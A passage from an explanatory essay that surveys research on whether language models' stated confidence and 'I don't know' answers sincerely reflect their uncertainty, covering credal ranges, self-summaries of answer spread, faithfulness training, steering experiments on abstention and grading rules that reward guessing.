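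This is better evidence of sincerity than the width is, because it connects the report with something else the model does. But in this kind of test the model picks an answer first and assesses the options afterwards, so it may give a high lower probability to whatever it has already said. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model's stated uncertainty is roughly rational, which they can't fully verify.

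### A range computed from five versions of a model

Researchers can also construct a range without asking the model for one. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) give one language model five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour. They train each adapter on a different sample of the same data, with different training settings, so the five versions of the model give different probabilities where the data doesn't settle the answer. An answer's lower probability is the lowest that any of the five versions gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

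The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns all the answers it can't rule out.

| | Sardines | Beans | Peaches | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tin | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Sardines |
| Second tin | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.15 | Sardines or beans |

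With the second tin, the system doesn't commit to an answer, because at least one version of the model gives beans a probability of 0.45 and at least one gives sardines only 0.40. It can rule out peaches, because every version gives sardines at least 0.40 and none gives peaches more than 0.15. For open-ended questions, the system writes candidate answers and groups those with the same meaning before applying the rule.

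Manchingal and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without anyone having to choose a confidence threshold. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were right. On questions about a passage of text, they committed 31 to 48 per cent of the time, but only 4 to 8 per cent when the researchers swapped in the wrong passage.

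These reports are clearly useful, but much of the benefit comes from having five versions of the model rather than from keeping their probabilities separate. When the systems based on Google's Gemma 2 answered only the 80 per cent of passage questions on which they were most confident, the range method got 85.0 per cent right, averaging the five versions got 84.5, and the original model got at most 79.5. The range helped more when the evidence was bad. On another set of questions, it scored 0.88 at telling wrong passages from right ones, compared with 0.72 for the best measure based on the average.

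There is also some evidence of calibration. When the researchers sorted the multiple-choice answers into 30 groups by confidence, the share of right answers fell within the computed range in 24 of them. Most of the misses were in the most confident groups, where five versions of one model tend to agree too much because they can all make the same mistake.

Each version has exact probabilities, however, and the range summarises how far they disagree, much as "40 to 70 per cent" might summarise the estimates of a panel of experts. The model hasn't reported this range, so it isn't a sincere report by the model. Adding a sixth version could widen the range but never narrow it, so the width depends partly on how many versions the researchers train.

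| | A range the model states | A range computed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the numbers | Text that the model generates | Probabilities or repeated reports that researchers compare |
| Can it be insincere? | Yes, if the model's state is different | No, because it isn't yet anyone's statement |
| What could change the width while the model stays the same | The wording of the prompt | The number of versions or repetitions |

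Yang and colleagues also compute their ranges from outside the model, using five repeated reports. Another problem is that a model like speaker B would get a wide range even though its credence was exact in every conversation.

A developer could give the model a computed range to include in its answer. The model could then accurately say "Five versions of me gave this between 40 and 70 per cent", though "I'm between 40 and 70 per cent confident" might be inaccurate.

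### Can a model describe its own spread of answers?

If you ask a model the same question 50 times, it may answer "Paris" 38 times and something else 12 times. A model that could describe this spread without being sampled repeatedly would have some insight into its own uncertainty. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for this ability.

The SelfReflect score measures whether a short summary contains the same information as 50 answers from a model. The researchers took a further answer from the model, removed one word, and asked a second model to fill the gap, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary is good, the second model's predictions should be nearly the same both times. Suppose the missing word is the surname of Australia's first prime minister. If the second model gives "Barton" a probability of 78 per cent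 after reading the answers but 70 per cent after reading the summary, the summary has slightly understated how often the first model says "Barton". The score is the average distance between the two sets of predictions, so lower is better.

| What Qwen2.5 72B did | SelfReflect score (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Gave its single most likely answer | 91 |
| Summarised the possible answers when asked | 94 |
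| Reasoned about the possible answers, then summarised them | 96 |
| Read 10 of its own answers, then summarised them | 85 |

The other models gave similar results. Their summaries were rarely more faithful than their plain answers, and models trained to reason did no better. But nearly all the models could summarise their own answers well if they saw a sample of them first. Training one model on 10,000 good summaries improved its score only on the questions it had trained on.

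After reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possibilities for about 85 per cent of the questions on which its answers varied, but also for about two thirds of those on which it always gave the same answer. The uncertainty it expressed was therefore only weakly related to whether its answers varied.

The summaries were still useful. Those written after reasoning contained the correct answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for plain answers. But it would be wrong to take the summaries as a description of what the model tends to say.

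Whether that makes the summaries insincere depends on whether the spread of repeated answers is the model's state of belief. Kirchhof and colleagues don't insist that it is. They use "honest" to mean only that a summary describes the answers the model could give if sampled many times. Their models are also older and mostly weaker than the ones in Smolin and Wilder's tests whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. And describing a whole spread of answers is harder than giving one probability.

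### Training a model to match its own answers

Developers usually train models to be calibrated, which requires knowing which answers are correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used only the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and estimated how often the model's other answers agreed with each one. They then added a phrase to each answer to match the level of agreement, such as "possible" for 50 per cent, "likely" for 65 per cent and "very likely" for 85 per cent, and trained the model on these rewritten answers.

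Their measure of success closely resembles the usual test of sincerity. For each answer, they take the gap between the confidence its wording expresses and the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. That share is the model's consistency, and it replaces b in |e − b|. They subtract the gap from 1 and average the results over different levels of consistency, so perfect agreement scores 1 and wording unrelated to consistency scores 0.5.

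OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 on questions about little-known facts. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions. The share of correct answers fell slightly, from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent. The mix of answers hardly changed, which is important because training could also raise the score by making the model repeat one answer more often.

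As an odd side effect of the training, about a third of the model's answers on the little-known facts included the word "impossible", because hardly any of its other answers agreed with them. One sample reads, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A person in this position would say "I don't know" rather than call their own best guess almost impossible.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained a model to give a confidence score for each sentence it writes. The training rewards scores that are faithful, meaning that they match how consistently the model says the same thing. It also rewards correct answers and calibration. The model then predicts what share of its own scores were faithful. If an answer is more faithful than average, the training gives its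 faithfulness more weight the closer this prediction is to the true share. For example, if 80 per cent of the scores are faithful, a prediction of 80 per cent doubles the weight, while a prediction of 30 per cent multiplies it by 1.75, or 1 + (1 − 0.5²). A second step turns the scores into phrases such as "probably".

Liu and colleagues report results up to 63 per cent better than those of standard reinforcement learning. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data, and accuracy didn't fall.

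If a model's consistency is its credence, these two methods provide the best evidence so far that developers can train a model to give sincere reports. But Keeling and Street's doubt about that assumption remains. Faithful reports also needn't be calibrated, because if a model gives the same false answer every time, a faithful report will express certainty. Eikema and colleagues point out that their model can still be confidently wrong.

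They succeeded where training in SelfReflect failed, probably because attaching one phrase to one answer is much easier than listing every answer the model might have given.

### "Might", "I don't know" and a score out of five

A model can express the same uncertainty differently depending on the form of the report. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 450 very short stories. In a typical story, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not in the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The story doesn't give enough information to answer, so the model should express uncertainty. In 150 of the stories, an extra clue settles the answer.

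The model could respond in three ways: by completing a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", by answering with the option of saying "I don't know", or by giving a confidence score from 1 to 5. It was consistently certain when the story settled the answer. When the story left the answer open, the model was wrongly certain in 14 per cent of cases when completing sentences, 27 per cent when it could say "I don't know", and 80 per cent when giving scores.

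The researchers then found 20 features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that pushed it towards words such as "might". They tripled the strength of these features in the cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Form of the report | Wrongly certain cases | Corrected by strengthening the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

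The words and the "I don't know" answers seem to draw on the same internal signal, while the scores hardly vary with it. This suggests that the scores are the least sincere of the three, since the model gives a 5 even when it has a signal of uncertainty that it can put into words. But the prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer without asking for the answer, so a 5 might instead mean "I'm certain that the story doesn't say".

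Mazzaccara and colleagues tested only one small model, with its reasoning turned off. For that model, words were clearly more useful than scores, but larger models that reason first tend to be less overconfident.

### What makes a model abstain

A model that says "I don't know" might be responding to its own uncertainty or might have learned to avoid certain kinds of question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared these explanations. They gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured the models' confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the models to report it. Then they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

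GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions and answered the rest with 69.1 per cent accuracy, up from 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence, measured from token probabilities, predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They measured the average difference in activity between questions where the model was more confident and those where it was less confident, then added or subtracted this difference as the model processed new questions. Gemma normally abstained 28.2 per cent of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per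 cent.

This is strong evidence that an internal state controls whether the model abstains, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the more and less confident cases by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so part of what they added may have been a tendency to choose or avoid the fifth option, abstaining. The results from the other stages make this less of a worry, because there the researchers measured confidence before giving the models the option to abstain.

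The models' stated confidence also helped to predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. This was true of all four models, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The connection between stated confidence and behaviour counts in favour of the statements being sincere, even where they are less useful.

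The experiment also affects how to interpret a model's "I don't know". If GPT-4o often abstains when its confidence is 70 per cent, its abstention doesn't mean it has no credence. Like speaker F's "I don't know", the abstention can mislead a listener who takes it to mean "I have no idea".

### Grading that rewards guessing

Models may also guess because their training and tests reward it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

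They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns nothing. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model with a credence of p expects to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. A model that wants a good score should therefore answer when its credence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

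This rule would make abstentions more informative, because a listener who knew the threshold could take "I don't know" to mean "I'm not more than 75 per cent confident". But that is true both of a model with a credence of 0.7 and of one with no credence at all, so the listener couldn't tell which it was. The rule also gives no guidance to a speaker whose credence range includes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, speaker A's expected score for saying "She has sardines" is −0.2 at the low end of A's range and 0.4 at the high end.

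One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculate how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. When GPT-4o could abstain in the test by Kumaran and colleagues, it gave wrong answers to 13.4 per cent of all the questions and abstained on 56.6 per cent, so its rate was 13.4/70, or about 19 per cent. The prompt told it to abstain if it saw no clearly correct answer, so it might guess more often without that instruction.

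A low rate of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right is useful, because it means the model usually abstains when it would otherwise be wrong. But the rate doesn't show how many such questions there are. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and answers 6 of the other 10 wrongly has a rate of 60 per cent. One that gets 20 right and answers 8 of the other 80 wrongly has a rate of 10 per cent, although it makes more mistakes.

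The rate doesn't measure sincerity either. A model that gives a wrong answer may have been guessing, or it may have had a high credence in something false. In the second case, a plain assertion matched its credence, and "I don't know" would have been less sincere.
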